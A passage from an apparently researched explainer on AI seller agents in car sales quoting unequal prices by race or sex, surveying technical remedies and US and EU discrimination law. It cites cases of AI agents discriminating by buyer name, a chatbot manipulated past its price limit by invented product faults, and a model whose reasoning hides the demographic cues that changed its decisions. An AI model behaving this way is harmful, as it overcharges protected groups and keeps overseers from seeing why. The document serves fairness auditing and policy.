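The study didn't vary the buyer's identity, but an auditor could adapt the method. The scripted buyer would make a single offer, and the auditor would vary the amount to find the price at which the seller agent accepts half the time. If that price is $20,700 under one name and $20,900 under another, a buyer with the second name has to offer $200 more for the same chance of acceptance. Counting acceptances at $21,500 might not reveal this difference, because the agent might accept every offer under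 both names. The same approach could measure how much more a buyer must offer before the agent stops asking for a deposit.

The dollar figure depends on how strongly the agent responds to price as well as on the cue. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some promoted headphones at more than twice the price of the alternative, so the method couldn't produce a dollar value for those claims. For GPT-4o, the same best-seller claim was worth 10% of the price for one pair of headphones and more than 26% for another, so an auditor would need to test many cars before putting a general dollar value on a name.

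## What design choices prevent unequal prices?

A dealer who finds a price gap can respond in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they let the agent decide. The table lists the most restrictive first, and a dealer can combine several.

| Remedy | What the agent still decides | How a gap can survive |
|---|---|---|
| One posted price, or a fixed discount schedule | Wording | Some buyers never ask for the discount |
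| A pricing component that never sees names or profiles | The price, based on the car and the buyer's offers | Groups bargain differently |
| A reference price | How far to move away from it | The agent guesses who will pay more |
| An instruction not to discriminate | Everything | The instruction works in tests but not in real conversations |
| A fairness penalty during training | Everything, with habits from training | The penalty covers only some kinds of unequal treatment |
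| Monitoring of accepted prices | Everything, until someone steps in | The company doesn't know buyers' groups, and lost sales leave no price |

### Setting the price outside the conversation

If every buyer pays $20,900 for the same car, a buyer's name can't change the price. A dealer who wants to keep some haggling can write a discount schedule in advance. For example, the agent could open at $21,500, come down by $200 each time the buyer refuses, and stop at $20,500.

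Ordinary software should apply the schedule, because a language model may not stick to it. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), a chatbot broke the price limit in its instructions when users invented faults in the product. Zhang and colleagues' simulated counterpart is safer because a program chooses the move and the price. A language model only writes the message, under instructions to repeat the exact price and add no new information. A dealer could add a final check that blocks any message with a different price.

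In the two-group example, a single price reduced the dealer's profit from $105,000 to $78,000. A discount schedule would recover some of that profit, but it could bring back a price gap. A buyer who refuses four times pays $20,700, while one who accepts the opening price pays $21,500. If Black buyers are more likely to think the first price is final, they will pay more on average. A paired audit would miss this. The dealer could prevent the gap by telling every buyer about the schedule, but then few people would accept the opening price.

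Equal prices don't guarantee equal access. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) distinguishes price fairness, where groups pay similar prices, from demand fairness, where similar shares of each group buy. At a $600 markup in the two-group example, everyone in group A buys, but only 30 of the 100 people in group B do. At a $200 markup, everyone would buy, but the dealer's profit would fall to $40,000.

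Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) proved that four kinds of fairness in pricing conflict: equality in price, in access, in buyers' surplus, and in how much non-buyers value the product. According to *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025), a seller can't achieve all four at once. *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (2024) makes the stronger claim that the result shows no two are compatible. That can't be true of every market, since the $200 markup equalises both price and access. But group A would still get an average surplus of $490 per buyer and group B $390, so a company has to decide which kind of equality it wants.

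### Hiding the buyer from the pricing component

A company can also split the agent into two components. The first talks to the customer and may have access to their name, but it passes only the car and the customer's latest offer to the second, which returns a price. The chatbot can then still use the customer's name to give more personal service, an advantage that Salinas and colleagues point out.

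The first component should give the pricing component only numbers and answers to fixed questions, such as whether the buyer has a car to trade in. If it can add a note like "seems keen, has a good job", it can pass on its stereotypes too.

Removing identity cues can stop an agent from reacting to a buyer's name, but it does little about price gaps that come from how people bargain, because a buyer's offers also reveal information. Alavi and Nozari could infer a buyer's price limit almost as well after deleting identity cues from the conversation. Priyanshu and colleagues found that blocking one kind of personal data sometimes made their shopping agents rely more on the rest.

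A salesperson who approves the final price could also undo the separation. Elmachtoub and colleagues cite McLaughlin and colleagues (2022), who found that removing group information from a prediction may not reduce disparities when a person makes the final decision.

### Giving the agent a number

The easiest remedy is to give the model a reference price, which nearly eliminated the gaps between names in GPT-4's suggested offers for a bicycle and a car. Salinas and colleagues also tried other numbers, such as chess ratings and the money a political candidate had raised. Across all their scenarios, a relevant number usually removed the gap.

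A dealer's agent has the list price but still has to estimate how much of a discount to give. The dealer could tell it that buyers of this model usually pay about $20,900, but the agent could still insist on a higher price from some buyers.

The usual price can also be biased. If the dealer calculates it separately for each postcode, or from past sales to similar customers, it will reproduce old disparities. Using one usual price per car for all buyers avoids this.

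### Telling the agent not to discriminate

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four anti-bias instructions on models that read résumés and decided whether to interview the candidates. The instructions ranged from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed fairness framework. In simple prompts, all the instructions together brought the average racial and gender gaps close to zero.

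The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, despite the same anti-bias instructions. The racial gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11.

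The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected the diversity language from Meta's careers page, but removing it left the gaps about the same size. A model told not to discriminate may therefore still do so, and in an unexpected direction.

Small changes to the prompt also had unpredictable effects. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt included the top-10% rule. A dealer's agent would have many such details in its prompt, including stock lists, sales targets and house rules.

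Reading the agent's reasoning wouldn't reliably reveal the problem. In one test, changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two other kinds of prompt in hiring, one asking the model to explain its reasoning and the other encouraging diversity and inclusion. Neither reduced bias consistently. They worked best on pay, where the models favoured men, but didn't remove the pay gap. Asking for reasoning also made models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, so a prompt meant to make an agent fairer could make it turn away more customers of every group.

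### Editing the model instead

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers edited these in three steps:

1. They ran the model on texts about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, u, along which the activations vary with race. They found a direction for gender the same way.
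2. They calculated the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
3. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation to the midpoint.

If v is the original activation, the edited one is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction. After the edit, that value is always b, whatever name is on the résumé.

In four models with downloadable weights, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the résumé signalled race through a historically Black college instead of a name, a signal that deleting names would not remove. The edit slightly reduced the models' general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points depending on the model.

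A dealer that reaches a model only through another company's service can't make this edit, though the model's developer could. The experiments tested the edit on yes-or-no decisions about résumés, and nobody has shown that it equalises prices in a long negotiation. An edited agent could still charge more to buyers who give in quickly.

### A penalty for unequal prices

Developers can also train an agent to treat people equally. They may need to do this in addition to ordinary reinforcement learning, which improved a model's answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups in a study by Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. GRPO, the training method they used, doesn't compare the answers that different people get.

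Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should matter. For pairs where it shouldn't, one of their methods adds the penalty

½(μ − μ′)²

where μ and μ′ are the average rewards for the model's answers to the two prompts. Their methods reduced the differences between groups while preserving the overall quality of the answers.

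A seller agent would need a slightly different penalty. If two buyers, A and B, look the same to the agent except for their group, the score for the pair could be

profit from A + profit from B − λ × |quote to A − quote to B|

The weight λ sets the agent's penalty for each dollar of price gap. In the two-group example, B accepts only 30% of the time, so quoting a $600 markup to A and $1,500 to B earns an average of $1,050 per pair. Quoting $600 to both earns $780. The unequal quotes earn $270 more but create a $900 gap, so a weight below 0.3 doesn't change the agent's quotes, and λ must exceed 0.3 to make equal prices the better choice.

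The penalty has to compare prices, because comparing profits could miss a gap. In an earlier example, markups of $900 and $1,100 each earned an average of $495 per buyer. A penalty on the difference in profit would be zero despite the $200 gap in price.

The model that Demir and colleagues used to score answers gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. They corrected for this by swapping the demographic words in the answers and scoring both sets under the same prompt. A reward in dollars avoids this bias, but the bias would return if the developer also rewarded the agent for a model's rating of, say, customer service.

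Even a well-designed price penalty misses some kinds of unequal treatment. The agent could quote both buyers the same price but end the talks with one of them sooner. If the penalty counts only completed sales, the agent can avoid it by refusing to sell to someone. The penalty also compares only buyers who behave identically, so it doesn't address differences in how groups bargain.

Nor does it stop the agent from charging everyone more. Some measures of fairness even reward this, as Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*, noticed. They used Jain's index, which for n groups with average prices g is

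J = (Σg)² / (n × Σg²)

The index is 1 when all groups pay the same. If two groups pay markups of $200 and $400, it is 0.90. If they pay $1,000 and $1,200, it rises to 0.99, although the gap is still $200. Maestre and colleagues therefore replaced each average price with its distance below the highest price the agent could charge, so that low, equal prices scored best.

Elmachtoub and colleagues show that another seemingly fair approach, making the seller's demand estimates equally accurate for each group, can leave customers worse off. In their model, the seller has already made each group's estimate as accurate as the data allows, so it can equalise the errors only by making the better estimate worse. It can make the group with the better estimate seem either more sensitive to price, which lowers that group's price, or less sensitive, which raises it. If the seller picks between these at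 random, a small move towards equal accuracy leaves customers worse off on average.

### Watching the prices people accept

A company can let the agent bargain freely and monitor the prices it reaches. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) gives a rule that the average prices for two groups must not differ by more than a set threshold, which a regulator could choose. If the gap exceeds the threshold, the company could switch to a posted price while it investigates.

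The company can compare the prices it quotes to different groups more easily than its customers can. Similarly, Born and colleagues point out that an employer usually has the data to compare what it offers women and men, while a job candidate can't see what advice an otherwise identical person of another gender received.

One dealership may have too few sales to detect a price gap, however. At the level of price variation assumed earlier, detecting a $100 gap takes about 1,270 negotiations per group, so a dealer with 50 sales a month to each group would need more than two years. Monitoring is more practical for a company that supplies the same agent to hundreds of dealers. That company should also avoid the mistake in Morla and colleagues' early draft, because the highest and lowest of six group averages will differ every month by chance.

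Accepted prices can also hide the worst treatment. If the agent quotes some women $21,500 and they leave without buying, the average accepted price excludes those quotes, so a company should track quotes and lost sales too.

The harder problem is that the company may not know its customers' race or gender. Suppose 50 Black and 50 white customers buy the same car, and 50 of the 100 pay $20,500 while the rest pay $21,500. If the company doesn't know which customers are Black, it can conclude only that Black customers paid, on average, somewhere between $1,000 less and $1,000 more than white customers. Elmachtoub and colleagues cite a method by Kallus and colleagues (2022) for calculating such bounds. More information, such as the racial make-up of each buyer's neighbourhood, could narrow them.

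The company could instead ask buyers about their race and gender after the sale and keep the answers where the agent can't reach them. Some people will decline, and those who answer may not be typical. But a company that refuses to collect this data gives up its best chance of finding a price gap.

### What buyers can do

Buyers can tell their own agents to haggle harder. In Khaki and Choi's simulations, begging increased buyers' profits, but disparities between groups remained. Each extra refusal would save a buyer $200 under the discount schedule above, but nothing when the seller uses a posted price.

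An intermediary could also reduce what sellers learn about each buyer. Alavi and Nozari propose three versions:

- An anonymising service turns the user's description into a generic request before the shopping agent sees it.
- The agent presents a different profile in each session.
- A service combines many buyers, so that no seller can link a conversation to one person.

They haven't tested any of these design choices. The best evidence for the first is that agents given only a secret budget revealed much less than agents given a description of their user. But agents that know less about their users are worse at shopping for them. For example, an agent that doesn't know its user wears headphones for eight hours a day may not ask whether a pair is comfortable.

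Pooling buyers spreads a markup among them instead of removing it. A seller might charge one group $10 more than another for the same headphones. If a pool has equal numbers of both groups and everyone pays the average price, each buyer pays $5 more than the lower price. Buyers who would have paid the lower price on their own therefore have a reason to leave the pool.

### Proving what the pricing agent used

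A buyer's agent could also demand proof of how the seller set its price. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) analyses this in a theoretical model. The proof can show which types of data the pricing agent used, or that the price came from a rule the seller had committed to in advance.

| Commitment | What the buyer can check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List price | The price is no higher than a public maximum | Doesn't show what data the seller used |
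| Disclosure | The seller has described its rule | Means little unless false claims are costly |
| Audit | An inspector has checked some prices | May come after the sale |
| Attestation, using cryptography or secure hardware | The promised program produced this price from the declared data | Costs more, and the declared data may be wrong |

Attestation could strengthen the second remedy in the first table by proving that a pricing program never received a name, but it couldn't rule out proxies for race or gender in the remaining data.

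A seller can also follow a fair-sounding rule and still charge groups different prices. Suppose it promises to leave each buyer 20% of what it thinks the headphones are worth to them. If its estimates run $20 too high for women, women will pay $16 more, and every price will still come with a valid proof that the seller followed the rule. Xie states that proving compliance with a rule doesn't show that the rule is fair.

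The same rule can prevent a sale. If the seller estimates that the headphones are worth $300 to the buyer, it asks for $240. If the buyer's agent values them at $250 and also insists on keeping 20% of that value, it will pay no more than $200.

Sellers might still offer proof voluntarily, because customers who feel overcharged may stop buying. In a field experiment cited by Xie (Anderson and Simester, 2010), seeing deeper discounts reduced later orders by 14.8% over 28 months among customers who had recently paid more for an item that then went on sale. But a seller could also use proof to justify a high price, by showing that it estimated the buyer would value the product highly, so Xie's model allows for too much verification as well as too little.

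### Can equal prices hurt poorer buyers?

The main objection to uniform prices is that they can take away low prices from people who need them. Most of ZipRecruiter's customers, for instance, would have paid less under personalised pricing than under the most profitable single price.

Suppose 100 buyers in group A would each accept a markup of up to $1,500, and 100 in group B would each accept up to $600. With separate markups, everyone buys. With a single markup, the dealer would earn $150,000 by charging $1,500 and $120,000 by charging $600. The dealer would choose $1,500, so nobody in group B would buy a car.

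In the earlier two-group example, a single price had the opposite effect and cut group B's markup from $1,500 to $600. Group B has the lower average limit in both cases, but in the earlier example a minority of its members would pay a lot. Whether a single price helps or hurts a poorer group therefore depends on how its members' limits vary, as well as on which group has the lower average.

The evidence on race in American car sales suggests that uniform prices would help minority buyers overall. Chicago dealers quoted Black testers higher prices, and Black and Hispanic buyers paid about 2% more in Scott Morton and colleagues' data. But some minority buyers would probably lose out. In Goldberg's survey, the minority buyers with the largest discounts did better than their white counterparts, and a posted price would eliminate those discounts.

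Dealers may lose little if they stop basing prices on race or gender alone. In Sagl's model of the truck market, pricing by demographics earned dealers slightly less than uniform pricing. Elmachtoub and colleagues also identify conditions under which a fairness constraint can raise profit, because it steadies a seller's unreliable estimates of demand.

To keep a product affordable, a seller can offer a discount based on income. Elmachtoub and colleagues studied access by income using data on a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis. Profit, customers' surplus and total welfare were all higher when the seller required similar take-up among richer and poorer people while setting prices than when it did so while estimating demand. A car dealer could offer a low-income discount to buyers of any race or gender, but requiring proof of income would make the discount harder to get for the people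 it is meant to help.

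## What does the law say when a company's agent quotes unequal prices?

Suppose a dealer tells a seller agent only to earn as much as it can on every car. A few months later, white men are paying about $20,500 for the same car that Black buyers and women are paying about $21,500 for. Nobody at the dealership asked for this difference or has noticed it.

The dealer's legal position depends largely on how the price gap arose. If the agent reacts to names and quotes Lakisha a higher price than Logan for the same messages, that is disparate treatment. The gap is disparate impact if the agent ignores names but lowers its price only for buyers who keep refusing, and Black buyers and women refuse less often.

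| Law | Whom it protects | If the agent reacts to names | If it reacts only to haggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1981 (US) | Buyers of any race, but not women as such | Unlawful if a court finds intent | Lawful |
| Unruh Act (California) | Buyers by race, sex and other traits | Unlawful if a court finds intent | Probably lawful |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Borrowers by race, sex and other traits | Unlawful for loan terms | Disputed, and only for loan terms |
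| Directives 2000/43 and 2004/113 (EU) | Buyers by race, ethnic origin and sex | Unlawful, whatever anyone intended | Unlawful unless the dealer can justify it |

### Race, contracts and intent

Section 1981 of title 42 of the US Code goes back to the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone the same right to make contracts that white citizens have. Congress made clear in 1991 that this includes a contract's terms, which would cover the price of a car. A Black buyer can sue the dealer without going through a government agency. A white woman who paid $21,500 can't use the law, because it doesn't cover sex.

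The buyer has to prove that the dealer discriminated intentionally and, since the Supreme Court's *Comcast* decision in 2020, that the price would have been lower if the buyer were of a different race. The second part is easier to test with an AI agent than with a salesman, because an expert can resend the buyer's messages under another name. The dealer could still argue that the agent was reacting to the social class a name suggests rather than the buyer's race.

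Intent is harder to judge, but it doesn't require dislike. Los Angeles made its female employees pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. In *Manhart* (1978), an employment case, the Supreme Court ruled this illegal even though the average was accurate. By the same reasoning, a salesman who charges Black customers more just because he expects them to pay it is discriminating intentionally.

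When a salesman quotes the price, a court can examine his reasons, and the dealership is legally responsible for what he does at work. If a program quotes the price instead, a buyer could argue that its choices are the dealer's, because the dealer chose the program, let it see names and kept the profit. The dealer would reply that nobody decided to charge anyone more because of race. A case over Workday's software for screening job applicants suggests that this reply has some force. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent, continue. A buyer can't bring a disparate-impact claim under Section 1981.

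The dealer's argument gets weaker if the dealer keeps using the agent after an audit shows that it reacts to names. Unfortunately, this gives a cautious dealer a reason not to run the audit.

Audit testers may not be able to bring the case themselves. The federal appeals court that covers Chicago ruled in 2000 that job testers who didn't want the jobs couldn't sue under Section 1981. Car testers who never meant to buy would probably face the same problem, but a real buyer could use their results as evidence.

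### Women have less federal protection

No general federal law bans charging women more than men for goods. The part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 on businesses open to the public doesn't ban sex discrimination, and it applies to places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres but not to most shops.

Many states fill this gap. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, for example, covers race, sex and several other traits in all kinds of businesses. A buyer who wins gets at least $4,000, four times the price difference in the car example, so even a small overcharge is worth suing over.

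A profit motive does not excuse discrimination under California's Unruh Act. In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), a man challenged "ladies' day" discounts at car washes and free entry for women at a nightclub. The businesses wanted more customers and had nothing against men, but the California Supreme Court ruled for him. In 1991, the same court ruled that the Act generally requires intentional discrimination. A woman whose quote rose because of her name would therefore face the same argument over whether the program discriminated intentionally. If she paid more because she gave in sooner, she would probably lose.

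California and New York also have "pink tax" laws, but these mostly cover price differences between two similar products, such as razors, when one is marketed to women and the other to men. They don't address two people paying different prices for the same car.

### When the agent also arranges the loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974, bans race and sex discrimination in any part of a credit transaction. A dealer who helps set loan terms usually counts as a creditor. A borrower can sue for actual losses plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

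ECOA wouldn't help someone who paid $21,500 in cash. But an agent that also arranges loans can profit from the interest rate instead of the price. Raising the rate from 6% to 8% on a five-year, $20,000 loan costs the borrower about $1,130. The agent could charge everyone the same price for the car and still leave Black buyers and women about $1,000 worse off by quoting them higher rates.

This question has already come up with human car dealers. In 1998, Black car buyers sued two finance companies, Nissan Motor Acceptance Corporation and General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), in federal court in Nashville. Each company set a minimum interest rate based on the buyer's credit, then let the dealer add a markup and keep a share of the extra interest. The policies never mentioned race, but the buyers argued that leaving the markup to dealers had a disparate impact on Black borrowers.

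The companies didn't record borrowers' race, so the buyers' expert matched loans to driver's licence records from states that recorded it. On average, Black borrowers in the Nissan data paid roughly twice as much in markups as white borrowers.

Both cases settled without a verdict. In 2003, Nissan agreed to cap markups at 3 percentage points on loans of up to five years and 2.5 points on longer ones. In 2004, GMAC agreed to caps of 2.5 and 2 points. Both companies also agreed to offer many minority customers preapproved loans without a markup. Most past borrowers got no compensation, partly because an appeals court in the GMAC case had ruled that individual damages didn't belong in that kind of class action.

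A cap limits the gap without removing it. A markup of 2.5 points on the loan above would still cost about $1,400.

Such cases became harder to bring after *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). The Supreme Court ruled that about 1.5 million women couldn't sue Walmart as one class over pay and promotions, because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion. Lenders have since used this ruling to defeat class actions over discretionary mortgage prices.

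A negotiation agent may undo some of that advantage. If hundreds of dealers use the same program with the same instructions, their customers have much more in common than if they had dealt with hundreds of salespeople. But dealers can often avoid class actions by having buyers agree to individual arbitration.

### Federal enforcement in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can change what federal agencies enforce and how they write their rules, but it can't repeal a statute.

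The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under ECOA, changed them a year later. For decades, its Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removes this test and states that ECOA does not provide for it. Lenders still may not treat borrowers differently by race or sex. They also may not use a neutral-looking proxy that they designed or applied intending to favour or disadvantage a group.

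That last condition matters for a profit-seeking agent. A lender who picks postcodes in order to charge Black borrowers more is still breaking the law. But if an agent learns during training that a certain turn of phrase predicts who will accept a higher rate, nobody chose that proxy with any group in mind.

The legal dispute is mainly about ECOA's wording. The law bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and the CFPB argues that this refers to a lender's reasons. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws, it relied on language about the effects of an action, which the CFPB says ECOA lacks. Opponents of the rule point out that ECOA makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional. A Senate committee also said in a 1976 report that courts and agencies were free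 to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The rule's supporters reply that a committee report isn't law, and that this one came two years after Congress wrote the ban.

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had already sued in Washington but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and both sides will file written arguments until January 12, 2027. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a second suit in federal court in Boston on October 29.

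Congress left the power to write ECOA rules for most car dealers with the Federal Reserve, which has its own version of Regulation B. In July 2026, the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, still showed a footnote to that version's general rule on using information about borrowers. The Federal Reserve had originally put the effects test in a footnote to that rule. So the test may no longer apply to a finance company but still apply, at least on paper, to the dealer who arranges its loans.

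A dealer faces little risk of federal enforcement over disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against dealers, announced in 2026 that it would stop bringing such claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, August 2026). The FTC will still pursue disparate treatment in lending.

The FTC also gave up a theory that could have applied to cash prices. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair business practices, and under President Biden the agency treated discrimination as one, including in a case against the dealer group Passport. The agency now says Section 5 doesn't cover discrimination at all. It has also agreed to loosen some of the obligations in earlier settlements with Passport and another dealer group, Napleton, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Rejects Disparate-Impact Claims Under Consumer Law*. This was probably the most promising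 federal route for a woman who paid $21,500 in cash.

Borrowers can still sue, and states can still bring enforcement actions. According to comments on the CFPB's rule, one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and the agency's new reading doesn't bind judges. But ECOA protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, so a finance company could use the new rule as a defence.

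Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). California's legislature passed a bill to step up state enforcement in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). Neither the announcement nor the bill is aimed at the cash price of a car.

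### Laws about personalised prices

Other laws regulate the use of personal data to set prices, whether or not the prices differ by race or sex. The FTC began studying this practice in 2024, when it ordered eight companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to explain their pricing services. Early findings in January 2025 described tools that could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The agency ended the study soon after Trump took office (Novak, 2026, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*).

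New York's disclosure law has been in force since November 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation, but customers can't sue under this law.

The law covers offers as well as advertised prices, so it could apply to a quote in a chat. If the agent used the buyer's name or browsing history to choose $21,500, the dealer would probably need to show the notice. It is less clear whether a buyer's counteroffers count as personal data. The law exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy rules, which may include dealers who arrange loans. The notice doesn't tell the buyer whether the price is higher or lower than anyone else's.

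California nearly went further in 2026 with Assembly Bill 2564, which would have restricted the use of personal data to set individual prices. Both houses passed the bill, but the Assembly missed the deadline for a final vote on the Senate's version on the last night of the session. State Senator Catherine Blakespear, a supporter, said the bill targeted customised prices based on information that companies have "bought or gathered about us". That would be a good description of a dealer's agent that set prices using a purchased customer profile, but a poor one of an agent that waits for the buyer to give in.

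In April 2026, Maryland became the first state to ban surveillance pricing, but its law applies only to grocery stores, so it wouldn't affect a car dealer.

### The European Union looks at effects

A buyer has a much easier case under European law. Directive 2000/43 bans discrimination by race or ethnic origin in goods and services offered to the public, and Directive 2004/113 does the same for sex. EU countries have to put both directives into national law, which is what a buyer would use in court. Both directives cover direct discrimination, which is roughly the same as disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which is roughly the same as disparate impact, and neither kind requires intent.

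If the agent charges more because a name signals race or sex, the dealer can't defend the higher price by showing that the group pays more on average. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers could no longer charge women and men different premiums, even where statistics supported the difference.

If the agent reacts only to haggling, the dealer has to show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Profit is a legitimate aim, but a buyer could argue that a dealer can make a profit with posted prices. Courts would have to decide how much profit a dealer must give up.

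Once a buyer presents facts that suggest discrimination, the dealer must prove there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), an equal-pay case, women showed that they earned less on average under a pay system that was impossible to understand, and the Court of Justice required the employer to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same approach would suit a pricing agent whose decisions nobody can explain. However, a single buyer knows only one price, and would still need a paired audit or sales data to suggest discrimination.

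Since May 2022, EU sellers have also had to tell consumers when an automated decision personalised a price. The duty applies to distance sales, such as those made online, and to sales away from the seller's premises. It would probably cover a car sold entirely through a chat, but not one the buyer agrees to buy in the showroom. As in New York, the seller doesn't have to reveal what anyone else paid.

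The EU's AI Act adds little. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not haggling over goods. So an agent that sold a car and also assessed the buyer for a loan could face much stricter duties than one that only sold the car. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It also bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting someone's age, disability or economic situation, though an extra $1,000 on a car probably wouldn't be significant enough.

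### Should there be new rules?

Supporters of new rules can point to the gap between American and European law in the dealer's case. The more a company leaves to a program, the harder it is to find a person who intended the result. Consumer groups made this point in their comments to the CFPB, naming automated lending and car loans as areas where intent is especially hard to prove.

The CFPB objects to disparate-impact rules mainly because lenders may consider race to avoid unequal results, and because uncertainty may discourage them from trying cheaper or better methods. The first is a real possibility with a negotiation agent, since a dealer could close the price gap by telling the agent to concede more to Black buyers, which would itself be disparate treatment. But the dealer could also use a fixed price, which requires no information about race. Critics of the CFPB's rule complained that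 the agency gave no examples of lenders behaving as it feared.

Retailers object to data rules because they fear losing loyalty programmes and individual discounts. The California Retailers Association told Novak that AB 2564 would endanger both and was too broad. Blakespear replied that companies offered discounts long before surveillance pricing, and that the bill would stop them from inflating a customised price and then pretending to reduce it. Most state bills try to exempt loyalty programmes and discounts for older people. The retailers are right that personalised prices can help some customers, and they would have helped most of ZipRecruiter's, but a dealer can offer a discount without knowing the buyer's name.

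Neither kind of rule would solve the whole problem. A ban on using personal data would stop the agent from basing prices on buyers' names but do little about a price gap that comes from haggling. A disparate-impact rule could cover that gap, but measuring it would require knowing buyers' race and sex.

Lending rules currently make it harder to test for unequal prices. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex, except where the law requires it or to test their own compliance. Lenders can also keep the results of some self-tests out of court if they fix the problems they find. If that protection covered tests of negotiation agents, dealers would have less reason to avoid testing, but a buyer who had already paid $21,500 could find it harder to prove what happened.
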